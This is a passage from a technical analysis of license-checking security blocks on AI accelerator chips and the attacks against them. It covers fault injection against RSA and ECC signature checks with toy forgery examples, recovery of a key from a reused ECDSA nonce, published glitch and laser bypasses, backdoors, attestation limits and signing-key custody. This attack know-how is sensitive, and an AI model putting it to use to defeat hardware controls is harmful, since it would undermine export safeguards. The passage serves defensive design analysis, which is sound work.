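Scanning and side channels can also help with attacks that do not involve secrets. A scan can show where the block compares *r* with the result of its calculation, and a power recording can show when. An attacker could use that information to decide which wire to cut or when to disturb the circuit. An attacker can also sometimes forge a server's attestation without its key. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) did this on Intel hardware in *DDRop*, using a small device that dropped selected writes to memory.

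## Attacks that need no secret

An attacker who cannot forge a license can still try to make a chip accept an invalid one. The verification key can be public, but nobody should be able to alter it or force the check to pass. The usual attack is fault injection, which disturbs a circuit, for example with a voltage pulse or a laser, so that it makes an error.

Gueron and Seifert (2006) argued that signature checking can be attacked even though it involves only public information. They described attackers who permanently change the stored key, briefly change the copy in use, or make the device skip a decision. Mask ROM protects well against permanent changes, because an attacker would have to edit the circuit around every copy of the key. It protects less well against brief changes, because the key can still be altered on its way from the ROM to the checking circuit.

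### Altering an RSA key

The danger of a changed public key is clearest in RSA, an older signature method. An RSA public key consists of a small exponent and a very large number called the modulus. To check a signature, a device raises it to the power of the exponent, divides by the modulus and compares the remainder with the hash of the message. The modulus is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor it can sign messages.

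If a fault changes a few bits of the modulus, the new number may be easy to factor. In 2005 Jean-Pierre Seifert proposed looking for a change that makes it prime. Take a toy key with the modulus 55 = 5 × 11 and the exponent 3. In binary, 55 is 110111. Changing one bit gives 110101, which is 53, a prime. An attacker can then easily work out that 28 is a valid signature for a message that hashes to 10:

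28³ = 21,952 = 414 × 53 + 10

With the correct modulus, 55, the remainder is 7, so a working device rejects the signature, but a device that misreads 55 as 53 accepts it. The attacker can prepare the signature in advance, but then needs the device to make exactly that error.

The altered modulus does not have to be prime. Muir (2006), in *Seifert’s RSA Fault Attack*, pointed out that any number with an easily found factorization will do, and estimated that about 5.4% of altered 1024-bit moduli qualify. There are 15 ways to change a group of four bits, so the chance that at least one of them is useful is

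1 − (1 − 0.054)<sup>15</sup>, or about 56%

If every pattern of errors is equally likely, the device will produce the right one after about 16 attempts on average. For a 2048-bit modulus, the share of useful numbers falls to 2.6%, and Muir concluded that six bits were enough for a better than even chance. The printed probability for six bits, 56%, appears to be based on 31 possible changes instead of 63. The same formula gives about 81% with 63 changes, and five bits would be enough for 56%.

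These figures come from a mathematical model that assumes the attacker can confine the errors to a few bits of the modulus and leave the exponent alone. In 2006 Muir knew of no published attempt to carry out the attack. Seifert was inspired by hobbyists who had unlocked Microsoft's Xbox game console by changing one of its internal values. Muir calculated that setting a single well-chosen byte of the Xbox's 256-byte modulus to zero would make the modulus easy to factor.

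A device can defend itself by comparing the key with a stored hash, but if the fault corrupts the key after this comparison, the device will still use it. A security block that stored only a hash of its key and received the full key with each license would have this weakness, so it should check the key again after checking the signature.

### Altering an elliptic-curve key

Small changes can also weaken an elliptic-curve key. The usual formulas for adding points do not use the constant term in the curve's equation, so a circuit that receives a point from a different curve may process it without detecting the error.

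On the small curve used earlier, *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2, the verification key was (0, 6). Changing one bit of the 6 gives (0, 4), which lies on the curve *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 16. The original curve has 19 points, and because 19 is prime, an attacker trying to work out how many times someone added a point to itself has to solve the whole problem at once. The new curve has 24 points, and because 24 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, the attacker can solve several much smaller problems and combine the answers.

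Schneider, Auer and Wagner (2025) studied this effect on full-size curves in *Fault Attacks on ECC Signature Verification*. A point on a 256-bit curve has 512 bits that a fault could change. They estimated an 80% chance that at least one of these changes leads to a curve weak enough to break in about a billion steps, which is little work for a computer. They used this approach to forge signatures in two relatives of ECDSA, ECGDSA and ECSDSA. On a 192-bit curve, the attack took less than six minutes on one processor core.

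The attack does not seem to work on ECDSA, the method in Petrie's main design. An ECDSA check adds *u*₁*G* and *u*₂*Q*, and both multipliers depend on the signature value *s*. After the fault, *G* and *Q* are on different curves, and the attacker must find one value of *s* that works for both. In ECGDSA only one multiplier depends on *s*, so the attacker needs to consider only the weak curve. Schneider and colleagues found no practical way to overcome this obstacle for ECDSA, but could not prove that none exists.

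ECDSA therefore tolerates small errors in the key better than RSA does. It gives no protection against an attacker who substitutes a complete key, which researchers have done on AMD's server processors. AMD's processors store hashes of the company's key in permanent memory and load the full key from a rewritable chip. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) made the startup code accept their own key by briefly lowering the supply voltage. The attack worked on three generations of the server chips with about $42 of equipment and left the stored hashes unchanged. It would not apply directly to a block with its whole key in mask ROM, because that block would not load a key from outside, but the block would still have to compare two numbers and act on the result.

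### Faults during the check

Schneider and colleagues also examined each step of the signature check to find which errors would help a forger. They identified ten attacks, five on ECDSA and five on EdDSA, a newer elliptic-curve method. Some make the final comparison give the wrong result, while others remove part of the calculation. If an attack removes *u*₂*Q*, for example, the result no longer depends on the verification key, as with the blank antifuse key described earlier.

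The researchers tried the ten attacks on Mbed TLS and wolfSSL, two widely used cryptographic libraries, and found ways to carry out seven of them. Skipping a single processor instruction could be enough. MCUboot and wolfBoot, the startup programs that use these libraries, already had defenses against faults, but those defenses did not cover the libraries. The researchers simulated the faults with a debugger, so the study does not show how often an attacker could cause them in a real chip.

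The proposed defenses add little overhead. The software compares intermediate results with the values they would have if a step had been skipped, and performs the final comparison more than once. wolfSSL added these checks as an option, and they made ECDSA verification on a 256-bit curve 0.04% slower. Schneider and colleagues suggest running the whole verification twice as a stopgap, and a security block could easily handle the extra work. With these measures, an attacker must cause several well-timed faults instead of one.

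Some other defenses would put a secret worth extracting back on the chip, which is the problem public-key checking avoids. Gueron and Seifert proposed mixing a short secret into the stored hash of the key, so that an attacker would not know the value the device checks keys against. They also recommended keeping public RSA keys secret where possible.

The study covers software, so it applies most directly to blocks built around a small processor, like those of Wenger and Hutter. A fixed circuit has no instructions to skip, but a fault can still change the bits it is processing.

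An attacker may also ignore the signature and alter the counter that holds the allowance. In a 48-bit counter, changing the highest bit from 0 to 1 adds about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, which take 23 hours at 1.7 GHz. In a 64-bit counter, the same change would add 172 years. The counter should therefore be no larger than necessary. Petrie suggests giving each block several counters that must agree. If one of them stored the complement of the allowance, a disturbance that pushed every bit in the same direction would not produce a valid pair.

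### Bypasses on a chip with glitch detectors

The RP2350, the Raspberry Pi microcontroller from the earlier hacking contest, has dedicated defenses against faults. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* notes that it has four glitch detectors, circuits that look for sudden disturbances. It also has a coprocessor that inserts random delays and double-checks important steps. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, nevertheless describe five successful attacks. The contest's goal was to recover a secret from the chip, so only some of them say anything about signature checks:

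| Method | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laser pulse | The chip hashed a different program from the one it was about to run | The signature check passed and unsigned code ran |
| Voltage drop | A restart command took a path with no signature check | Unsigned code ran |
| Power interruption at startup | The chip misread its security settings | Disabled cores and debugging came back, exposing the secret |
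| Two electromagnetic pulses | The chip failed to lock a page of memory | The secret became readable |
| Ion-beam imaging | Nothing, since the attacker imaged the memory cells directly | The OR of each pair of cells became readable, but not the two separate values |

Of these attacks, the laser attack most closely resembles getting a false license accepted. The signature and the verification key were both genuine, but the signature belonged to other data. A security block could have a similar vulnerability if it checked one copy of a license and then read the amount of work from another. Giving every license the same fixed amount would remove that vulnerability.

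The detectors missed these faults for different reasons. Their designers had calibrated them for a 150 MHz clock, but the program that Muench and colleagues attacked with voltage drops ran on a slower clock. Laser and electromagnetic pulses can affect a small area without disturbing the detectors elsewhere on the chip. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the detectors caught many voltage glitches at their highest setting but missed enough to make attacks feasible. The company lowered its estimates of how well the detectors worked, how hard it was to cause several faults in a row, and how much a laser attack would cost.

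Later revisions of the chip fixed most of the flaws. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, then attacked the A4 revision. The A4 keeps backup copies of its stored security settings, but a single unprotected register can override them while the chip runs. Laser pulses changed that register and turned a disabled debugging port back on, which eventually exposed a test secret. The signature check remained intact. Plin concludes that redundancy must extend from the stored setting to the circuit that enforces it. In a security block, that would mean protecting the key, the comparison, the counter and the connection to the function the block controls.

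Like the RP2350, Espressif's ESP32 microcontroller has proved vulnerable. Delvaux, Mune and colleagues (2024) bypassed all the security features of a version that Espressif had redesigned to resist faults. Both chips are inexpensive, and no comparable test of a current AI accelerator appears to be public. Accelerators have much smaller transistors. An H100 has about 100 per square micrometer, so a laser spot one micrometer wide would disturb dozens at once. That makes a precise change harder, though an attacker may not need one.

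### How much thousands of blocks help

Petrie expects faults to be a problem for any single check. The proposed answer is to make an attacker succeed thousands of times, in physically separate circuits that perform their checks at different moments. If *p* is the chance of defeating one block, and the blocks fail independently, the chance of defeating all *N* of them in one attempt is

*p*<sup>*N*</sup>

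With 10,000 blocks, a method that worked on each block 99% of the time would have only about a 2 in 10<sup>44</sup> chance of working on all of them. At 99.9%, the chance would still be only about 1 in 22,000.

But this formula assumes that the attacker has to start again after every failure. In Petrie's design, a block that has gained an allowance keeps it until it is used or the chip loses power. An attacker could therefore leave the chip idle and defeat the blocks one at a time, which would take *N*/*p* attempts on average. For a method that works 1% of the time, that is a million attempts, or about 12 days at one per second.

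The original formula would apply again if any failed attempt cleared every allowance on the chip. Petrie suggests glitch detectors that each reset the counter in their own block. Resetting every counter on the chip after a single alarm would be much stronger, but an honest owner would need 10,000 new licenses after each false alarm.

Even without such a reset, repeating the attack could cost too much. Plin's equipment cost about $250,000 and, after careful preparation, restored access in as little as five seconds. At five seconds per block, 10,000 blocks would take 14 hours. If the attacker gained half a day of computing in return, keeping 10,000 chips running would require more than 10,000 laser stations, costing over $2.5 billion. Petrie's main adversary is a secret project with about $1 billion. The comparison is rough, because the five seconds were for one register on a small chip and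 an attacker might build cheaper equipment. It suggests that the blocks help mainly by multiplying the cost of attacking each chip, which matters only if the attack has to be repeated often. A fault that added years to a counter would undo much of the benefit.

### Failures that blocks share

Ten thousand copies of a lock are no better than one if the same trick opens them all. Suppose there is a probability *c* that some shared weakness defeats every block at once. The attacker's overall chance is then

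*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*<sup>*N*</sup>

If *c* is 1%, the total can never fall below 1%, however many blocks the designer adds.

A flaw in the block's design is the most obvious shared weakness. In June 2026, Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* described how to take control of the startup process on Apple's A12 and A13 chips. Part of the flaw it exploits is in code that nobody can change, so an update cannot remove it from phones already sold. A similar mistake in a hardwired security block would remain in every accelerator until its owner replaced it.

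The power supply is another shared weakness. A drop in the supply voltage can reach many blocks at once, whereas a laser affects one place at a time. If all the blocks began checking a license at the same moment, one drop could disturb the same step in each. Varying the timing reduces this risk. If each of the 10,000 blocks waited for a random one of 1,000 possible intervals, a single drop would catch about 10 of them at the vulnerable step. An attacker would need about 9,800 drops to catch every block, assuming that each block caught gained an allowance and that later drops did not erase earlier gains.

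Testers could also detect the RP2350's random delays from outside the chip through side-channel measurements, according to Raspberry Pi. Thousands of blocks working at once would be harder to follow. The designers could also divide the blocks among several separately regulated power supplies, though this would take up some chip area.

The random number generators could fail together too. An attacker who biased them might make blocks repeat their nonces. In the worst case, every block would produce the same fixed nonce. If the license covered only the nonce, one genuine license would then unlock every block on every chip with the same verification key. Combining several random sources, as Petrie proposes, would not help if the same disturbance affected all of them. Including a chip and block number in each license would stop owners from sharing licenses, and a block could refuse to work if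 it produced the same nonce twice in a row. But if the delays came from the same generators, one weakness would still affect both the nonces and the delays.

Petrie would reduce these risks by putting several types of block on each chip. If three designs each had an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all three had one would be one in a million. But independence is hard to achieve, because engineers tend to overlook the same things. Schneider and colleagues examined startup programs written by different teams, all of which had taken faults seriously, and found unprotected cryptographic libraries in every program.

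### Going around the blocks

Petrie warns that an attacker could avoid having to defeat a block by rewriting a program to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. The attack would need no laboratory, and one person could share the program with every other owner. The remedy is to audit the layout and make sure that several blocks control every path for computing or moving data.

Finding every path is harder on an accelerator than on a simple chip, because accelerators contain many interchangeable cores. Manufacturers already sell chips that work with some faulty cores switched off. If each block controlled only its own core, an attacker who defeated a tenth of the blocks might get about a tenth of the chip's performance. In the formula, *N* should therefore be the number of blocks that a useful program cannot avoid, which may be far fewer than the chip contains. Placing some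 blocks on the routes to memory, which every large program needs, would raise *N*.

An attacker might also bypass the license check through a factory test mode, because a signal that switched off all the blocks would be a single target. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes such a target on Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip used in cars. The chip contained a hidden startup program for factory tests, which fuses disabled before sale. The team re-enabled it with a voltage fault and gained full control of the startup process. Nvidia confirmed the result and said its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. An accelerator would be safer if the factory tested it with genuine licenses and the design had no such signal.

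### Editing the circuit

An attacker can also use a focused ion beam to cut or connect wires permanently. Petrie argues that the features of chips below 7 nanometers are too small for the most common editing machines. If the checking transistors were right beside the ones they control, a mistake in editing would probably ruin the chip, and duplicating the counters would mean the attacker had to make more than one edit per block. Designers could also put some blocks in hard-to-reach places, such as the logic layer inside a stack of memory.

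If an edit took ten minutes, 10,000 of them would occupy one machine for about ten weeks. At the $200 an hour the University of Washington charges for its ion beam, this would cost about $330,000 per chip, or 11 times the price of an H100, and $3.3 billion for 10,000 chips. A machine precise enough for the job would probably cost more to use. Redundancy is therefore a stronger defense against editing than against voltage faults, because no single edit can reach thousands of separate blocks.

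That advantage disappears if the blocks depend on a common wire, such as a test or reset line. Small features also protect only the parts built from them, and wires in a chip's upper layers are much wider than those near the transistors. The signal that carries a block's decision should therefore stay in the lowest layers.

### Backdoors

Someone on the design team or at the factory could avoid all this work by changing the block before production. Without adding a second key or breaking the signature check, a saboteur could alter the random number generator so that it produced the same sequence each time the chip started. The nonces would look random in an ordinary test and the block would reject every forgery, but the owner could save the licenses from one session and reuse them after each restart.

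Inspectors could detect this by restarting a chip many times and comparing its nonces. They would miss a version that behaved normally until it received a special signal, unless they reconstructed the circuit from images of sampled chips. Blocks that count licenses instead of generating random nonces would not have this weakness.

Sabotage could also harm the people who buy the chips. One of Petrie's goals is that nobody should be able to use the blocks to shut out legitimate owners, leak their data or change their results. Each block sits in the path of the owner's computations, so a malicious one would be well placed to do all three. Buyers would have as much reason as the authorizer to demand an audit.

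## What a chip without secrets cannot prove

Authorization needs only a public key on the chip, which lets the chip check that a license came from the authorizer, but this check proves nothing about the chip that requested the license. In attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity, software or state, and an outside party checks the signature. The signature is evidence about the chip only if the chip holds a signing key that nobody else has.

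Petrie's main block sends out only a random nonce. A laptop can also produce a random 128-bit number, so the authorizer cannot be sure that a request came from an accelerator. Adding a serial number does not help, because the laptop can copy that too. (Toll units have the same limit, since anyone can encrypt a challenge with Nvidia's public key.) A made-up nonce does little harm, because no block will accept a license for a nonce it did not generate, so the danger is a genuine nonce from the wrong chip.

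### One registered chip and one diverted chip

Suppose that chip A is registered with the authorizer and runs in an approved data center, while a smuggler has taken chip B abroad. A's owner has an account with the authorizer and is helping the smuggler. Petrie does not work through this situation, so the answers below are deductions from what each message contains, assuming that nobody has broken the signature method or defeated the blocks.

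In the main design, the license covers only the nonce. The smuggler's chip, B, generates a nonce, the smuggler emails it to the accomplice, and the accomplice submits it as if it came from their own chip, A. The authorizer signs it, and B accepts the license. The authorizer cannot refuse B, because nothing in the request distinguishes B from A. It can refuse the accomplice, but that would stop all of the accomplice's chips.

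Next, suppose that every license also names a chip and that each block compares the name with an ID stored beside it. O'Gara and colleagues list a device ID among the possible contents of a license. If the accomplice requests a license for A using B's nonce, neither chip will accept it, because A did not generate the nonce and B's ID does not match. The authorizer can now refuse B by never signing a license that names it. But the authorizer still doesn't know which chip, if any, sent a request, because anyone can put A's ID in one.

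Apple already uses this method for software updates. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, an iPhone's request includes a nonce, a list of the software to be installed and the chip's ID. If Apple still permits that software, its server adds the ID and signs the result, and the phone later checks the signature and the ID. An owner therefore cannot copy an old version's approval from one phone to another. Apple's *Glossary* describes this 64-bit ID as "not considered a secret". Each processor also has a secret 256-bit key, but that key is for encrypting the owner's data.

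The ID must be hard to change. Writing about the 2024 firmware scheme, Petrie warned that with an editable ID, one license could serve thousands of chips. Nonces prevent that kind of copying in the later design, but an owner who could give B the ID of A would still escape a refusal. Antifuses offer only partial protection if the factory leaves them unlocked. An attacker who can turn 0s into 1s can convert one random 64-bit ID into another with a probability of

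(3/4)<sup>64</sup>, or about 1 in 100 million

If a million IDs are registered, an attacker could rewrite the IDs of about 1% of diverted chips to match registered ones. Locking the ID against further writes or storing its complement would prevent this.

Each block also needs its own copy of the ID, because an attacker could tamper with a single wire that carried it to all of them. For 10,000 blocks, the copies would take 640,000 antifuses. Petrie's counter-based blocks don't need an added ID, because their nonces already begin with a permanent block ID. An authorizer that knew which block IDs were on which chip could refuse to authorize any specific chip.

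A separate verification key for each chip has almost the same effect as an ID. On the small curve used earlier, let A have the key (0, 6), for which the signing key is 7, and let B have (10, 6), for which it is 3. The signature (9, 7) is valid on A for a license that hashes to 10. On B the same check gives

15*G* + 4 × 3*G* = 27*G* = 8*G* = (13, 7)

The *x*-coordinate is 13 instead of 9, so B rejects the license. The authorizer can refuse B by not using B's signing key, but it still cannot tell who is asking. The main advantage of chip-specific keys is that one stolen signing key unlocks only one chip, although a thief who broke into the authorizer might steal every signing key. Chip-specific keys also rule out mask ROM, and they need eight times as many antifuses as 64-bit IDs.

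Only the fourth case gives the authorizer evidence about the sender. Each chip holds a secret device key and signs its requests, and the authorizer has a list of the matching public keys. A request with chip A's signature must have come from that chip or from someone who has its key.

But the signature does not show that A generated the nonce. In Petrie's design an untrusted processor collects the nonces, so the accomplice could pass B's nonces to A's signing circuit. A would sign them, and B would accept the resulting licenses. To prevent this, either the nonces must reach the signing circuit by a path that the owner cannot alter, or the license must also name a chip.

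Even a genuine signature doesn't show where the chip that made it is, because the request can pass through any number of computers on the way. Timing the reply can limit how far away the chip could be. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a trusted server at a known location sends a request and gets the chip's signed answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) says that such measurements can typically locate a chip only to within a country, and that they depend on a reliable device identity. If the chip has no secret key, any computer near the server could answer in its place.

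The signing circuit would have to be fast. One like Wenger and Hutter's takes about 14 milliseconds at 100 MHz. If an authorizer subtracted this delay, someone who had extracted the key could sign on a faster computer and appear up to 2,100 kilometers closer.

| Method | Can the authorizer refuse a named chip? | Can it tell which chip is asking? | Can it learn where the chip is? |
|---|---|---|---|
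| License over the nonce alone | No, only a customer | No | No |
| License over the nonce and a public chip ID | Yes, if nobody can change the ID | No | No |
| Separate verification key for each chip | Yes, if nobody can change the key | No | No |
| Request signed by a secret device key | Yes, if the chip signs only its own nonces | Yes, while the key stays secret | Only roughly, and only with timed replies |

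A public ID that nobody can change is therefore enough to address a license to one chip. It cannot prove where the chip is, who has it or what software it runs. The authorizer's records show who registered chip A, but A may have changed hands since then.

### Limiting the number of licenses

An authorizer can limit the number of licenses it signs even if it cannot identify individual chips. If a customer has registered 1,000 chips, the authorizer can refuse to sign licenses for more than 1,000. Diverted chips could then run only on licenses meant for registered chips, so total licensed computing could not exceed what the registered chips could do at full speed, however many chips smugglers acquired. To run 10,000 diverted chips, accomplices would need to find that much unused capacity among registered chips.

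Some spare allowance for diverted chips might be easy to find, because the allowance counts operations and many chips are not always busy. If a customer's 1,000 chips did 60% of the work they were licensed for, the unused allowance could keep 400 diverted chips running at full speed. Broken chips that stayed on the register would free up more allowance.

The authorizer also has to replace licenses lost in restarts, which erase a chip's remaining allowance. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If each interruption had required restarting one eight-chip server, replacements would have added about 0.2% to a schedule of two licenses per chip per day, enough to license about 35 diverted chips for the same period. If each had cut power to the whole cluster, replacements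 would have outnumbered scheduled licenses by more than four to one. Without attestation, the authorizer cannot check how many chips restarted, so it should set a fixed limit on replacements.

Adding a chip ID solves the problem of spare licenses, because chip B cannot use a license that names chip A. But neither an ID nor a limit helps if the registered chips are the ones that disappear. The smuggler with the Malaysian shell company could have registered all 2,400 chips before sending them to China. The licenses would have kept arriving, and the chips would have kept working. Petrie's 2024 paper relies on random inspections to address this. If inspectors find that chips are missing, the regulator stops licensing them. With IDs, it could do so without cutting off licenses for the customer's remaining chips.

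### Chips with keys of their own

Other designs put a secret on the chip to do more than addressing. EPIC, a 2008 activation protocol, was meant to stop a factory from making and selling extra copies of a customer's chip. Maes, Schellekens and colleagues (2009) call this approach active hardware metering, because the factory has to contact the design's owner about every chip it produces. They analyzed EPIC and a related scheme and proposed more efficient and secure versions of both.

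EPIC adds gates that make the chip compute wrong results until it receives the right unlocking value, which is the same for every chip of that design. Activation uses two pairs of keys. The design's owner keeps a private master key, and the public master key is part of the chip's circuitry, much like the verification key in a security block. Each chip also generates its own pair when it first powers on, then sends out the public key and keeps the private one.

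The owner encrypts the unlocking value with the chip's public key, so that only that chip can decrypt it, and signs the result with the private master key. The chip checks the signature with the public master key, decrypts the value with its own private key and unlocks itself.

So the chip's secret protects the unlocking value in transit, but it does not prove that the chip is genuine. The order of the messages would let a dishonest factory generate a key pair on a computer, send the public half to the owner and decrypt the reply to learn the unlocking value. The factory would still have to alter the chips to use that value, because an unaltered chip accepts only messages signed with the master key. EPIC could limit how many working chips leave the factory, but because activation happens only once, it could not stop a chip that was diverted a year later.

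OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes a public device identifier and a separate secret root key for each chip. The identifier is 256 bits long, and software can read it. It includes 16 bits for the maker, 16 for the product and 64 that identify the individual chip and might encode its position on the wafer. Software cannot read the root key after manufacture.

The chip derives its identity keys from the root key, the device identifier, a hash of the permanent startup code, its debugging settings and other values. If someone turns on debugging, the chip derives a different key, which no longer matches the certificate issued at the factory. A valid signature is therefore evidence about the chip's state as well as its identity.

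OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes two certificates. The first attests to the hardware and the first two stages of startup software. The second attests to the next stage and the chip's owner, meaning whoever last completed OpenTitan's ownership transfer. If a thief skipped the transfer and left the software unchanged, the second certificate would still identify the previous owner.

A chip can generate its own secret, or factory equipment can generate the secret and write it into the chip. The equipment is much faster, but it has held a copy of every secret. When the chip generates its own, the secret never leaves the chip, and the factory receives only the public key.

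A chip that signs also depends more on its random number generator. Each ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number *k*, and using one twice reveals the key. Suppose a chip on the small curve has the device key 7 and uses *k* = 5 for two reports, which hash to 10 and 11. The signatures are (9, 7) and (9, 11), and the repeated 9 gives the mistake away. An observer can compute, modulo 19,

*k* = (11 − 10) ÷ (11 − 7) = 1 ÷ 4 = 5

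Knowing *k*, the observer can work out the device key, as in the earlier example.

A repeated random number could let the owner reuse an old license in a block that only checks licenses, but in a chip that signs, it exposes the private signing key, which lets anyone who recovers the key impersonate the chip from then on.

### Enclosures that erase the key

In their proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), Petrie and colleagues accept that the chip will hold valuable secrets and add defenses to protect it. They would seal each accelerator and its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which observes the data and instructions going in and out and signs statements about the accelerator's work. If sensors detect tampering, the enclosure erases the secrets on both chips, including the signing key.

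These statements would allow much more precise rules than a license can. Guarantee processors could add up the computation that many accelerators contributed to one model and report only that the total was below a legal limit. They could also confirm that a developer had tested a model for dangerous abilities, without revealing the model. An authorizer could then renew licenses only for developers who supplied such evidence. A chip that only checks licenses cannot distinguish a weather simulation from a banned training run.

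Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to detect a break-in. A fine mesh of conductors can cover the enclosure, with a circuit that detects changes in its resistance or capacitance. The circuit needs a battery, because an attacker would otherwise unplug the machine first. Alternatively, the device can derive its key from the exact electrical properties of the mesh, so that drilling through it changes the key. That method needs no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in milliseconds.

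Erasing the key stops the device from signing statements, but does not by itself stop the accelerator from computing. If the goal is to enforce a rule, tampering has to disable the chip before the attacker can turn off enforcement. Ways to disable it include a burst of high voltage from stored charge, thousands of antifuses that make the chip unusable, and a small amount of nanothermite, an explosive-like material. Where inspectors can visit, an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering may be enough. Each device could also send a regular "all OK" signal, and inspectors would investigate any device that stopped sending it.

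No such enclosure exists for accelerators. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the main US standard for cryptographic hardware, and none had to dissipate as much heat as an accelerator, which can produce up to 1,200 watts per chip. An accelerator enclosure would have to let cooling air or liquid through while keeping probes out, and it would make repairs difficult. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

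### What a stolen device key allows

Someone who steals a device key can sign false reports. They could claim that a chip was idle while it was training a banned model, or that it was in an approved country when it was not. Shen and Qin's BadFuse attack exposed the secret behind device reports on an AMD server. False reports can be worse than no reports, because the authorizer might rely on them to renew the chip's licenses and send fewer inspectors.

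One compromised device can also make messages from other devices less trustworthy. In the encrypted network that Petrie and Aarne propose, each device shares one temporary key with every device that receives its data. An attacker who took over one recipient could use that key to forge messages from the sender. To counter this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with its permanent private key.

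Whether licensing still works after a thief steals a device key depends on what the licenses cover. Suppose the thief uses chip A's key to sign a request containing chip B's nonce. If licenses cover only the nonce, the authorizer will approve the request and B will run. If they also name the chip, the authorizer will issue a license for A, which the thief cannot use to run B, even if extracting the key destroyed A.

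This suggests a design with two separate parts, though it is a deduction from the protocols above and nobody appears to have built it:

1. The security blocks check licenses with a public verification key, a nonce and a public chip ID. They hold no secrets and take no input from the attestation circuit.
2. A separate attestation unit, ideally inside an enclosure, holds the device key and signs reports. The reports go to the authorizer, which uses them to decide whether to issue a license.

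The attestation unit must not be able to write to the blocks' IDs or verification keys, or an attacker who took over the unit could use it to compromise the licenses. Each part should have its own random number generator. OpenTitan is a partial precedent. It checks signatures on its software each time it starts, but its secure boot procedure creates an attestation certificate only when the chip was restarted for that purpose. The OpenTitan project also advises that any backup for its key system not rely on the main system's secrets.

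If A's device key leaked, the authorizer could cancel the certificate and go on licensing A by its ID, perhaps with shorter licenses and more inspections. It could do the same if a false alarm erased the key. An honest owner could then keep using the chip but could no longer prove things about it. Continued use would be impossible if the enclosure destroyed the accelerator after every alarm.

Separation does not help when the authorizer bases its decision on a false report. If a smuggler extracted A's key without damaging A, a computer near a landmark could use the key to falsely confirm A's location while A ran abroad. The authorizer would keep sending licenses addressed to A, and they would work. It could cut A off as soon as it discovered the deception, but it would need an inspection or other outside evidence to discover it.

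Petrie suggests, as future work, that the security blocks could sign a record of the computations they allow. That would put a secret in each of thousands of blocks that now have none. If the license check never used those secrets, a thief who extracted one could use it to falsify that block's part of the record, but not to make the block accept a license.

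## Who holds the signing key

When the chips hold no secrets, licensing depends on a single secret, the signing key. Anyone who has it can license any chip with the matching verification key, and nobody can license those chips without it.

A thief who had the signing key could sign unlimited licenses, perhaps for years before the authorizer noticed. Forged licenses pass every check, honest owners see no change in service, and most blocks keep no record of past licenses. Blocks that count their licenses would help a little, because an inspector who found a diverted chip could compare its count with the authorizer's records.

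If someone destroyed the key, every chip would use up its allowance and then, as Petrie warns, stop permanently. If the authorizer refused to sign, the chips would stop just as quickly, but the authorizer could reverse that decision. An attacker who copied the key before destroying the original would have the most power, because every owner would then need licenses from the attacker.

### Two signing keys that failed

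In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read people's email. The key signed the tokens that online services use to identify logged-in users, so the hackers could forge a token for any account. According to a 2024 report by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, they reached 22 organizations and more than 500 people and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. One victim was the Commerce Secretary, whose department enforces the export controls on AI chips. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after the replacement process caused an outage. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key.

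The State Department discovered the intrusion in its own mail logs, but a smuggled accelerator running on forged licenses in a private building would leave no such trace.

Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with ECDSA but used the same secret number *k* every time. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow announced that it had calculated private keys from these signatures, without breaking into Sony, using the same arithmetic that exposed the device key in the small-curve example. Days later the hacker George Hotz published another of the console's keys. Owners could then run their own software and pirated games, and Sony's updates only partly repaired the damage.

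An authorizer that signs billions of licenses could repeat Sony's mistake with any of them. A common safeguard is to calculate *k* from the signing key and the message, so that different licenses get different values. Before releasing a signature, the authorizer can also compare its first number, *r*, with those of earlier signatures, since a repeated *r* reveals a repeated *k*.

### Protecting the key against theft and loss

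Petrie recommends keeping the key in hardware security modules (HSMs), hardened devices that store a signing key and use it without releasing it. An HSM makes the key hard to copy, but it will still sign for an intruder who takes over the computer that sends it requests. The intruder can get licenses only while that access lasts. A limit on signatures per hour, enforced inside the HSM, would reduce how many licenses the intruder gets.

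Petrie also recommends encrypted backups in several places. Each full backup makes loss less likely but gives thieves another target. Splitting the key into parts, so that a thief needs several of them, can reduce both risks. Suppose that each storage site has a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of destruction in a given year, all independent:

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that someone steals the key | Yearly chance of losing it |
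|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 1% |
| Three full copies | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Three parts, all needed | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Three parts, any two enough | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Five parts, any three enough | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The 1% is only an illustration, and real sites are rarely independent. If they all used the same model of HSM, one flaw could expose every part.

Using a separate key for each batch limits the damage from either kind of failure, but misuse of even one batch of 10,000 chips is on the scale that Petrie wants to prevent. And if the same HSMs hold every batch's key, a thief who defeats them can sign licenses for the whole fleet. The keys would have to be kept in separate buildings with separate staff, which is much more expensive.

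### Four possible custodians

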